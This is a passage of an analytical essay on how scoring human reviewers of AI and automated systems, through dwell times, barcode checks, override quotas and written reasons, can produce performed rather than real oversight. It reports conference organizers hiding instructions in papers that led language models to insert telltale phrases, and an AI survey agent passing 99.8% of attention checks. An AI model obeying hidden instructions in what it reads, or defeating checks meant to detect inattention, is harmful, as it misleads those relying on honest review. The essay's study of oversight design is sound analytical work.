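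The study also supports a more hopeful reading, which Mueller and colleagues give equal prominence. The warnings changed drivers' behavior. Long periods of disengagement became rarer, and all but one of the 16 lockouts came in the first three weeks. The driver who accounted for 12 of the lockouts got quicker at responding. The researchers take this as evidence that well-designed safeguards can encourage safer driving, and suggest testing systems that warn earlier and escalate faster.

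Several short lapses may well be safer than one long lapse of the same total length. Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment and the driver has five seconds to notice it. A driver who looks away for 30 seconds will miss any hazard that appears in the first 25. If the driver instead looks away ten times for three seconds each, with long looks at the road in between, they will look up in time for every hazard. Real drivers need time to understand what they see, and IIHS notes that lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. But a system that breaks up long lapses could prevent crashes even if the driver learns to game it.

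This benefit carries over to people who watch an agent work and can stop it within seconds, since they are in much the same position as the driver. It doesn't carry over to people who review finished cases, because they decide each case once and can't catch a missed error by paying attention again later. A claims reviewer who reads only every second case carefully misses the errors in the rest, however short each lapse was.

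The study has serious limits. It had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and some received far more reminders than others. No comparison group drove without reminders, so we can't tell whether the reminders caused the extra disengagement. Drivers may have disengaged because they came to trust the car, and they might have let go of the wheel even more without the reminders. The researchers examined behavior only around reminders, so they don't know how attention changed over whole trips, and they could not code where the driver was looking for about a third of the first-stage reminders. The month may also have been too short to show drivers' long-term habits.

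A driver also learns from Autopilot within seconds whether a nudge of the wheel was enough, and can test its limits several times in an hour. A reviewer whose dwell time feeds into an annual appraisal gets far less practice, and so will probably take longer to learn what satisfies the check, unless the software shows a running total or colleagues pass on what works.

IIHS describes a companion study that gives some indication of what better reminders achieve. It followed 29 drivers of a 2017 Volvo with Pilot Assist, in three groups that used successive versions of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. The first two groups became more distracted over the month. The third, which had an updated reminder system, did not, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers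 also changed how they recruited drivers between groups, and could not say whether the software explained the difference.

### Drivers who were looking straight at the obstacle

Newer systems use cameras to track a driver's head or eyes. This should be a better measure than checking for hands on the wheel, which a driver can imitate with a knee. Looking at the road is also closer to supervising a car than holding the wheel is.

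An experiment from before the Autopilot study shows that even a perfect measure of gaze would miss some failures of supervision. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the car approached an obstacle that it would not avoid, and 21 drivers (28%) crashed into it while looking at it. Neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. In the researchers' view, the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

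People may expect less danger on a test track than on a public road, so the 28% is not an estimate of ordinary crash risk. Still, a camera would have rated these drivers as attentive until the collision. They were looking at the relevant information, which is what evidence-opening is supposed to guarantee, but they did not expect that they might have to act. Similarly, five participants in the coding-agent experiment had evidence of a defect on the screen and did not recognize it.

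A camera can still show that someone was not watching, for instance when a driver looks at a phone for ten seconds. But Mueller and colleagues write that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, and that such systems can at best infer engagement from behavior.

### Thirty-nine seconds in a dormitory

Jails have scored watchfulness for much longer than carmakers have, and jails use the records to appraise and discipline staff. California's Title 15 regulations require staff to check on every person in a local jail by direct visual observation at least once an hour. Some jails require checks every 15 or 30 minutes for people at higher risk.

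*Title 15 Compliance Officers & Safety Checks* (1998), a Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department standing order for one county jail, last reviewed in August 2026, describes staff scanning barcodes at checkpoints as they walk through the housing units. The scans feed a compliance dashboard, which a supervising deputy must keep visible on a screen at all times, and each shift reports its scanning percentages daily. Staff must also look for breathing, movement, injury and other signs of life or distress, but a scanner can record only that somebody reached the barcode.

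The county's inspector general examined the quality of these checks at two other jails in a 2026 review, which Henry describes in *L.A. County jail deputies’ safety checks decline when supervisors aren’t watching* for the *Los Angeles Daily News*. Inspectors watched security footage of 171 checks in one dormitory at Men's Central Jail over two weeks in October 2025. The checks were on time, but the inspectors judged only 2%, or three or four checks, adequate. On about 93% of the checks, staff did not enter the bathroom as required, although a man had been fatally injured in that dormitory's showers two years earlier.

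The inspectors used a lenient standard, counting a cell as unchecked only if the staff member did not move their head or looked away from the cell entirely. Strict grading therefore probably doesn't explain the 2%, though the figure comes from one dormitory that the inspector general had reason to examine.

Checks took 39 seconds on average to cover 82 people, or about half a second per person. But one glance across a dormitory can take in several bunks, so duration alone was a poor guide to whether a check was adequate. In footage from two units at another jail, Twin Towers, checks averaged 38 and 39 seconds, and the inspectors rated about 90% of them as adequate.

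No threshold on average duration could have separated the bad unit from the two better ones. The layouts differ, and Henry does not say how many people were in the Twin Towers units, so staff there may have had more time per person. Even so, a supervisor comparing average times would have found nothing unusual in the dormitory. LAist reports that county supervisors have since voted for changes that include making sure staff spend the appropriate amount of time on cell checks. More time could help, but deputies could also meet a longer minimum by walking the same incomplete route more slowly.

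The units differed in where staff walked and whether they turned their heads, which inspectors could see on video. These are still measures of behavior, though more detailed ones. Even at Twin Towers, staff often walked quickly and rarely broke stride, so they could pass the inspectors' test without confirming that everybody was alive.

### Exemplary while the inspectors watched

The inspectors also visited both jails in December and January with the jails' leaders and watched staff do their checks. The performance was "exemplary". At Twin Towers, staff looked into each cell for several seconds and used flashlights to get a response from the people inside. But footage from before and after the visit showed staff there walking past the cells without pausing, and the average check took under a minute. Staff at Men's Central Jail skipped entire parts of the required route.

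Hospital staff near a hand-hygiene auditor behaved similarly. The jails, however, already had cameras and a permanent electronic record of every check, and neither kept the unobserved checks up to the standard of the observed ones. Staff seem to have responded to what they expected somebody to examine. The scans went to a dashboard, while probably nobody watched most of the footage.

The inspector general concluded that the staff did not need more training, because the visits had shown that they knew how to do a proper check. This reasoning applies only partly to AI review. A deputy can do a good check on demand because it is a simple physical routine, but a reviewer who lacks the skill to recognize subtle errors can't start doing so because an inspector is present. If reviewers did better work when observed, that would show they were making too little effort the rest of the time, but if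 their work stayed the same, they might still lack the skill.

In the better checks, the deputy also used the flashlight to see whether the person reacted. If the person stirred or covered their eyes, the deputy learned something they couldn't have learned by just walking past the cell. That reaction is harder for a deputy to fake because it depends on the state of the person in the cell as well as on what the deputy does.

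Haley Broder, who chairs a county commission that inspects the jails, told Henry that commissioners often see sheets or towels blocking the view into cells. She described deputies scanning barcodes outside cells they could not have seen into. The inspector general has recommended installing more barcodes so that staff have to complete the full route. That would make it harder to skip part of the dormitory, but a deputy could still walk the whole route without looking up.

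The Sheriff's Department told Henry that it had strengthened training, electronic monitoring and supervision, and that it had disciplined 81 staff members over safety checks since 2022. It also objected to any suggestion that deficient checks had caused deaths. The inspector general had questioned the quality or timing of checks in about 40% of the 253 deaths in custody from 2020 through 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many of those deaths better checks would have prevented.

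### Auditors who approved incomplete checks

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department already had a procedure for judging the quality of safety checks. Under its *Safety Check Audits* (2025), software randomly selects a check from the same shift on the previous day, and a supervisor watches the footage and comments on the quality of the check. Sergeants at each jail are to do at least five of these audits per shift, and a more senior officer is to audit one of the audits.

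This design is good in principle because staff can't know in advance which checks a supervisor will watch. But the inspector general found that the sergeants had no standard criteria. Some approved checks in the Men's Central dormitory even though staff had not walked the required route, and others approved checks at Twin Towers even though staff had not looked into every cell. Random selection can keep staff from preparing for an audit, but it can't make the auditor look more carefully than the deputy did. The sergeants also face the same temptation to complete the record, because their own audits are recorded and counted.

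One death suggests that repeating a check may add little. In July 2024, staff at a Los Angeles County jail carried out 19 hours of poor checks without noticing that a man had died, and his body had stiffened by the time anyone did. The department reprimanded 20 deputies. At one check an hour, staff would have had about 19 chances to notice. If each check had had an independent one-in-five chance of revealing the death, all 19 would have missed it only about once in 70 such cases.

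We hear about this case because everyone missed him, so we can't use it to estimate how often that happens. But it is a reason to doubt that the deputies' lapses were independent. They worked with the same obstructions and customs, and each may have assumed that somebody would have noticed earlier. An organization that adds a second and a third reviewer to an AI decision faces the same problem if the reviewers all rely on the same habits.

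### Logs that met the deadline

Two earlier investigations suggest that the problem extends beyond one jail system. The California State Auditor's *San Diego County Sheriff’s Department* (2022) examined 30 deaths in that county's jails. In several cases with video, staff had glanced into a cell for a second or less, sometimes without slowing down. In one case, deputies looked briefly toward or into a person's cell at 2, 3 and 4 a.m., then at 5 a.m. found the person unresponsive, with signs of having died several hours earlier.

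San Diego's policy required supervisors to review the logs to confirm that staff had made the checks at varying intervals within the time allowed. It did not require them to watch any video, although a senior official said that some did informally. All three hourly glances would have passed a check of their timing. The auditor selected cases in which someone had died, so the findings can't show how common such glances were on other nights. The department also disputed the audit's approach and conclusions.

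The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Los Angeles Police Department Metropolitan Detention Center* (2016) is better evidence of how often this happens, because its investigators chose most of their footage at random. They watched video of 198 checks at the city's busiest police jail and found that 163, or 82%, fell short of the rules. Staff never entered the cell block in 137 of those cases and inspected only part of it in the other 26.

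That headline figure needs adjusting, because about half of the failures involved cell blocks listed as empty. The rules required checks there too, but most people would consider skipping them much less serious. Staff properly completed two of the 85 checks due in empty blocks. In occupied blocks they completed 33 of 113, a failure rate of 71%. Skipping the empty blocks was not entirely harmless, since investigators saw a man spend about two hours in one after detectives took him there for an interview, and his presence was not logged.

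This police jail still kept its main record on paper, and investigators found that the logs often gave the wrong times and the wrong number of people. So poor checks did not begin with barcode scanners. In the county dormitory, which had scanners, the checks were reliably on time, but most were still poor. This rough comparison suggests that electronic scoring can make checks more punctual. Nobody measured the quality of the dormitory's checks before the scanners arrived, so we can't tell whether scoring improved it, worsened it or had no effect.

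A complete check took no more than four minutes when the investigators walked through the police jail's cell blocks with department staff, inspecting the cells, bunks, showers and bathrooms. Even that short time may have mattered, since staff in many blocks had to repeat the check every half hour.

The inspector general's recommendations included routine audits, the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported. The following year the department audited its own jails and found compliance of 97% to 99%, according to LAPD's *Custody Services Division Audit* (2022). The department had issued reminders, begun new training and told staff to enter cell blocks, so part of the improvement may be real. But one of that audit's two recommendations was for staff to document when a safety cell is empty, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was in paperwork. The 82% failure rate and the later compliance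 figures are not a before-and-after comparison, because the 82% came from outsiders watching video of one aspect of the work in one jail.

### Reviews that a language model wrote

Barcodes and steering sensors measure physical presence. An organization that wants evidence of thought usually asks for writing, because it assumes that people have to understand a case to explain their view of it. Language models have weakened that assumption. In academic peer review, for example, reviewers can use them to produce the required assessment without assessing the paper themselves.

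*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to reply to authors' responses. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as fully AI-generated.

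Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram had a commercial interest in the subject. A reviewer may also read a paper carefully and then ask a model to turn rough notes into prose, so AI-written text alone is weak evidence of faking. The association with late submission is stronger evidence, because reviewers short of time have the most to gain from skipping the reading.

The organizers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning detected some reviewers' use of language models without having to judge writing style. They put instructions in the submitted papers, hidden from human readers, that told language models to include particular phrases in their reviews. These phrases appeared in about 1% of all reviews, from about 500 reviewers who were not allowed to use language models. The organizers rejected nearly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

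These reviewers owed reviews because they had their own papers under consideration. They had to deliver a review to protect something they cared about more, much like an employee who must write a rationale before closing a case. The 1% is a minimum, since the trick could not catch anyone who deleted the phrases or pasted in only part of a paper. It still amounts to hundreds of violations by people who knew the rule and had their own work at stake.

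Paid annotators, who label or summarize text for researchers and AI developers, have similar incentives because they earn more by finishing faster. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers on a summarizing task used a language model when given no instructions about it. Asking them not to and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were good but unusually alike. Summaries from workers who were asked not to use models contained less of the essential information.

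That last finding complicates the idea of performed engagement. The model helped if the purpose was a good summary, but a better text is useless for finding out what a person thinks if it doesn't come from that person. A rationale for overriding an AI is usually meant to show what the overseer thinks, even though managers may grade it on the quality of the text.

Simple attention checks offer little protection. Online surveys often include questions that tell respondents to choose a particular answer, so that people who are not reading can be identified. Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys by itself and reported in 2025 that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. Careless people fail these questions because they have not read the instructions, but a language model always processes the text. A tired human reviewer can therefore fail the check while one who has handed the entire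 job to software passes.

Delegation creates a further problem when the reviewer is checking an AI's output. A reviewer who asks a language model to assess another model's decision may get a fluent defense of the other model's mistake, particularly if the two models learned from similar data. The organization's log would then contain a human decision with a detailed, specific reason, even though the process no longer included any independent judgment.

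### What a direct test would need

Of all these groups, only the drivers were supervising an AI, and their monitoring led to a warning or a lockout rather than an appraisal. A direct test for office work would randomly assign people who review AI outputs to three groups. The first would work without any mention of logging. The second would know that the software recorded their dwell time and file openings, but that nobody would judge them by it. The third would know that these figures affected their pay or rating. The researchers would include known AI errors and measure how often reviewers caught them and how often they overrode correct outputs, as well as the scored signals.

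The second group separates the effect of being recorded from the effect of being scored. The jail evidence suggests that the two can differ a lot, since cameras recorded every check but staff changed their behavior when senior people came to watch. The test should also run for weeks. Autopilot drivers needed about a week to learn how the reminders worked, so most people in an hour-long experiment would not yet have discovered what the score required.

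Such a test would also have to be fairly large, or its result could be misleading. Suppose scoring really does improve judgment, raising the catch rate from 40% to 50%, and also adds a minute to average dwell time. If reviewers' average dwell times have a standard deviation of a minute and a half, about 36 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the extra minute. The same chance of detecting the better catch rate would require about 385 independent judgments of known errors per group. But one person's judgments are not independent. With ten errors per reviewer and a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, each group would need about 730 judgments, or 73 reviewers.

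A study with 36 reviewers per group would therefore probably detect the longer dwell time but would have only about an even chance of detecting the better judgment. Researchers could easily report that scoring had increased dwell time without improving judgment, when it had done both.

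## What happens when disagreement with the machine is counted?

Overriding the AI just to look engaged can harm the person the case concerns, because an override changes the decision, while padding dwell time or opening evidence for show does not. If a hiring manager rejects a good applicant to show some disagreement with the AI, the applicant loses an interview. Leaving the application open for three minutes without reading it makes the applicant no worse off than closing it at once.

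Employers can also push the override rate in either direction. A company that bought an AI to cut costs may press for few overrides, which leaves the AI's mistakes in place. One that expects an audit may press for enough overrides to show that its reviewers don't approve everything automatically, and reviewers then add new mistakes by overriding correct decisions.

### Four hours either way

One of the best-documented cases of pressure to agree with the machine comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought in 2020. naviHealth manages the care of people who leave hospital for a nursing home under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by finding people in a database of six million with a similar diagnosis,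 age, living situation and physical abilities. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the company in a series of articles, some of which appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

Ross and Herman found that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Staff who did not comply faced dismissal, according to *Denied by AI*, the series' award entry on the Online Journalism Awards site.

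The entry describes the 1% as an overall target rather than a limit for each patient, so extra days for one patient could mean fewer for others. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. One percent of that is 3.4 days. If one patient needs an extra week, the case manager can stay within the target only by sending others home a total of 3.6 days earlier than predicted. After arguing successfully for one patient, the case manager would have a reason to argue less for the next.

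nH Predict estimated 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A naviHealth medical director had cited the prediction in finding that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative". The doctor had adopted the machine's estimate in a decision that was supposed to rest on the patient's condition. Payment stopped in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so the case cannot show what the later target did.

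The company denies that the algorithm makes such decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, says the tool is a guide for families and caregivers, and coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Staff who can lose their jobs for missing a target like naviHealth's still have a strong reason to treat the guide as a rule, though a company could conceivably set such a target to plan its budget.

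### What the lawsuit has and hasn't settled

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose coverage ended after about 19 days of rehabilitation. The judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

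The court has not decided that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's March *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made care recommendations. UnitedHealth must also produce documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict. These records could show whether agreement with the algorithm affected anyone's pay or job. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until December 31, 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

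News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The low appeal rate also means that a reviewer who wrongly agrees with a denial will rarely hear about it.

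Denial rates give the critics some support. The court's March order cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. In a July letter, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cites federal data showing that naviHealth refused nursing home residents admission to skilled nursing care nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did. But neither figure isolates the effect of the staff target, and the second measures admissions, while the target concerned how long patients stayed.

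### Judges whose departures went to Congress

Counting disagreement may discourage it even among people who are very hard to fire. US federal judges, who are appointed for life, have worked since 1987 with sentencing guidelines that turn the offense and the defendant's criminal record into a recommended range of months. The guidelines are a rulebook, not an AI, but a judge can likewise reject the recommendation. Lawyers call a sentence outside the range a departure.

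In 2003 Congress passed the Feeney Amendment to reduce departures below the range. It required judges to give specific written reasons for departing, and it required appeals courts to review the grounds afresh instead of deferring to the judge. It also gave Congress access to sentencing records that could identify individual judges. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that collecting such information could look like an attempt to intimidate judges.

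According to the US Sentencing Commission, about 65% of sentences fell within the guideline range in fiscal year 2002 and about 72% in 2004. In *Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior* (2010), Beth Freeborn and Monica Hartmann found that judges became less likely to go below the range, even after accounting for differences between offenses and offenders. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in January 2005, the share of sentences within the range dropped to about 62%.

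These changes fit the idea that judges responded to scrutiny, but the amendment also changed the law on appeals and removed some grounds for departure. A judge could have complied simply because a departure had become more likely to fail on appeal. The figures also cannot show whether sentences got better or worse, since there is no agreed correct sentence to compare them with. They do show that a lower departure rate need not mean that judges had come to think better of the guidelines.

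Judges also had a less visible way to disagree. The guidelines base the recommended range on facts the judge finds, such as the quantity of drugs involved, so a judge who finds a smaller quantity gets a lower range without departing from it. Max Schanzenbach and Emerson Tiller, in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines* (2007), found that judges used both departures and factual adjustments to reach the sentences they preferred. Of the two, only the use of departures depended on how closely the judges' politics matched those of the appeals court above them. A claims reviewer could similarly avoid a recorded override by re-entering a patient's details until the AI recommended the desired result and then approving it, which would be logged as agreement.

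### Contradicting good advice to look able

In *Anti-herding and Strategic Consultation* (2004), the economist Gilat Levy explained how the opposite pressure can arise. In her model, experts care about both their reputation and being right. Able experts have good information of their own, so they have reason to contradict a public recommendation more often than weak experts do. Observers therefore take disagreement as a sign of ability, which tempts experts to disagree too much.

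Suppose each case has two possible answers and the AI is right 85% of the time. A veteran reviewer is right 95% of the time and a beginner 60%, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. The veteran should follow their own judgment, which means overriding the AI in 18.5% of cases, while the beginner should always accept the AI's answer. A manager who sees only their override rates will correctly conclude that the one who overrides is the expert.

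If the beginner learns this, they can start overriding too. Even if they override only when they sincerely disagree with the AI, they will be right in only 21% of those cases. Matching the veteran's override rate of 18.5% makes the two reviewers look equally independent to the manager, but it cuts the beginner's final accuracy from 85% to about 74%.

Levy also found that some experts would decline free advice. But concern for reputation can instead lead people to copy others. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described managers who do this because capable people tend to receive similar information, and because a mistake does less harm to a manager's reputation when others have made it too. Whether scrutiny makes a reviewer agree or disagree with an AI therefore depends on which the reviewer thinks will look more competent.

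### Fifty blurred images

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether scrutiny makes people defer to AI more or less in a real but short job. In July 2025 he used Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, to hire 450 Americans with experience in labeling data or similar work. Each worker identified the objects in 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories, and gave their own answer first. If the AI disagreed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

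The job paid $10, with a chance to be invited back for $20. A human resources specialist would score the workers, and the firm would use the scores in deciding whom to rehire. One group knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the AI-assisted task.

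| Outcome | Reliance on AI private | Reliance on AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Same, counting only images where the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time spent on the first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |

Over 50 images, the workers whose reliance was visible gave about 1.4 fewer correct answers than the private group, and they did not become better at recognizing the AI's mistakes. Visibility reduced the benefit of the AI's help about as much as making workers ignore the AI at random. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the private group's switches, the average benefit fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible group's 20.3.

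This is some of the most direct evidence on performed engagement with an AI. The watched workers took about 10% longer over their first answers and disagreed with the AI more, which would have looked like careful review on a dashboard. The extra time is the less certain of the two results, since it was significant only at the 10% level. The workers' accuracy before seeing the AI's answer rose slightly, well within chance, but their final accuracy clearly fell.

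Almog told some of the watched workers that the specialist knew about their good record on Upwork, but they relied on the AI no more than the other watched workers did. They seem to have worried about appearing unsure of themselves. When workers could choose one strength for their public feedback to emphasize, 26% of those told that the feedback would also reveal their use of AI chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 12% of the private group.

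The workers had reason to fear a penalty, judging by how they rated one another. Almog asked returning workers to score other workers' profiles, and paid them more if a partner they rated highly went on to do well. They added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI, so three extra switches lowered a colleague's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

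Almog's model shows how such a penalty affects a single decision. Let *p* be the worker's confidence that their own answer is right, κ the chance that the AI is right, and λ the reputational cost of switching, expressed in units of accuracy. Someone who cares only about accuracy should switch when *p* is below κ. With a penalty, they switch only when

*p* < κ − λ

If κ is 0.85 and workers expect the 0.36 penalty they imposed on one another, they will keep any answer they are at least 49% sure of. A reward for agreeing with the AI makes λ negative, so workers switch even when they have good reason to trust their own answer more than the AI's. In the model, any reward or penalty for agreement lowers accuracy because it moves the confidence threshold for keeping an answer away from the optimum.

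That conclusion assumes that the threshold was in the best place before the penalty. Reviewers with automation bias defer too much, and a penalty for agreement might move them closer to the right threshold. The testers in Anthropic's study, for example, approved 86% of the dangerous commands and might have caught more if they had been more suspicious. In Almog's task, disagreement was likely to reduce accuracy because no worker alone was more accurate than the AI. His experiment is good evidence that people change their decisions to look independent, but the loss of accuracy would be smaller, and might become a gain, where the AI is less accurate or reviewers trust it too much.

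### The same mark from a colleague and from an AI

Even when their oversight isn't scored, reviewers don't treat all of an AI's mistakes alike. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where it deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Teachers could easily work out the right mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

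When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Their own marks were an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark when the original was labelled as an AI's, and 1.38 points when it was labelled as a colleague's. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location raised the difference to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

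Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw harshness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague. Each teacher marked only one exercise, and nobody was evaluating them. In a school, time pressure or an angry parent might matter more than the label.

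The result still matters for counting overrides, because it suggests that a single override rate can hide who bears the errors. Suppose an AI gives 100 marks that are too harsh and 100 that are too lenient, and a teacher corrects 40 of the harsh ones and 60 of the lenient ones. The teacher has corrected half the errors, but 60 students still have marks that are too low. If a manager demands more overrides, the teacher could comply by lowering more of the lenient marks, which wouldn't help those 60 students. A log that separated upward from downward changes would at least show the imbalance.

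### "Will monitor"

Many organizations ask reviewers to explain each override, as the ICO's toolkit recommends. Hospitals and clinics have long done this. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and often prompts them for a reason when they override a warning. These warnings mostly follow fixed rules, but a doctor's choice to accept or reject one is similar to a reviewer's choice to accept or reject an AI's output.

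In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Sarah Slight, Diane Seger and colleagues compared the reasons prescribers gave for overriding drug interaction warnings with what happened next. They chose the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode these warnings most often and examined eight overrides from each, 496 in all. They judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate ones, the prescriber had said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the patients' charts showed that monitoring took place in only 43 (36%).

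In about one in six of the 496 overrides, prescribers said that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the researchers found no evidence of this in the records. Some of the prescribers may have been right, since patients can tell a doctor things that never get written in the chart, and another clinic may have done some of the monitoring missing from the records. The study selected the prescribers who overrode most often, so the figures probably don't describe doctors in general. Still, the reasons were unreliable even though nobody seems to have been grading them. Many doctors may have meant to monitor the patient and forgotten, or clicked the option that would close the window fastest.

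A reason of this kind is more useful than a general explanation because it commits the doctor to something the organization can check. Software could look for the blood test a few weeks later and remind the doctor if it is missing. The reminder would protect the patient even if the doctor had chosen the reason carelessly, because a drug combination that is safe with monitoring may not be safe without it. Reasons such as "clinical judgment" or "does not match the file" give an auditor much less to follow up.

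Requiring reasons also makes disagreeing more work. If approving an output takes one click and overriding it takes a minute of writing, a busy reviewer has an incentive to approve. The Feeney Amendment put a similar burden on judges who departed from the sentencing guidelines. Requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals as well would make the effort more equal, but reviewers would have to learn of the request before they decide.

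### A quota with two ends

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing a reviewer's override rate with the AI's measured error rate. An employer could easily turn this comparison into an expected range of override rates and flag anyone outside it, reasoning that very low rates suggest rubber-stamping and very high ones suggest carelessness or hostility to the system.

An override rate can look normal whether the overrides are good or bad. Karen Nanji and colleagues, in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), studied about 157,000 prescribing warnings. Doctors overrode 78% of the warnings about patients with poor kidney function and 77% of those about allergies. When the researchers reviewed a sample, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Any range of acceptable override rates that included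 77% would almost certainly have included 78% too.

A band also works badly for individual reviewers, even when the employer chooses it sensibly. Suppose each reviewer handles 200 outputs a month and the AI gets 5% of them wrong. The good reviewer from the earlier override-rate calculation, who catches 80% of errors, again overrides 4.95% of outputs on average. The employer sets the band at 3% to 7%, which allows 6 to 14 overrides a month.

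| Reviewer | Overrides a month | Errors caught, out of about 10 | Chance of a flag each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviewer who ignores the band | 9.9 on average | 8 | 14% |
| Reviewer who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reviewer who overrides ten outputs at random | 10 | About 0.5 | 0% |

The good reviewer has more than an 80% probability of being flagged at least once in a year by chance alone. The band catches the reviewer who approves everything, but only until that reviewer learns its limits and overrides ten outputs at random, which takes a couple of minutes. This makes things worse for the people affected, because approving everything leaves 10 errors in place, while the random overrides correct about half an error on average and spoil more than nine correct results.

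The quota would affect good reviewers too. One who has made 14 overrides with a week of the month left has a reason to let the next error through. This is most likely when the AI has developed a fault and makes many errors in a short time, which is when corrections matter most. A reviewer with only five overrides on the last afternoon will look for a sixth, and may choose a case where the person affected is unlikely to complain.

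The band also becomes outdated when the AI changes. If an update cuts the error rate to 1%, the good reviewer will average 3.6 overrides a month and fall below the minimum in about 85% of months. To stay inside the band, they would have to invent two or three overrides in a typical month, nearly all against correct outputs. An employer could recalculate the band after each update, but would need a new estimate of the AI's error rate each time. Basing the band on other reviewers' override rates avoids that work, but if everyone else in the office rubber-stamps, a rate near zero will be normal and the one careful reviewer will be flagged.

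### Using the band as an alarm

A band for override rates is more useful if a rate outside it leads only to a closer look at the cases. When a team's override rate drops from 5% to 0.5% in a week, the AI may have improved, the cases may have become easier, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Someone can find out which by first checking whether the system or the mix of cases has changed, then rereading some of the cases. A high rate should be checked the same way, because a reviewer who overrides unusually often may be the first to have noticed a fault.

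For this to work, the flag should not affect the reviewer's rating or pay. Keeping the limits secret would help less, because a reviewer who sees colleagues called in after months with few disagreements will soon guess the minimum. If being called in means only that a supervisor rereads some cases, an honest reviewer gains very little by guessing correctly. A reviewer who approves everything would still want to avoid the flag, so the supervisor should also reread cases from reviewers within the limits.

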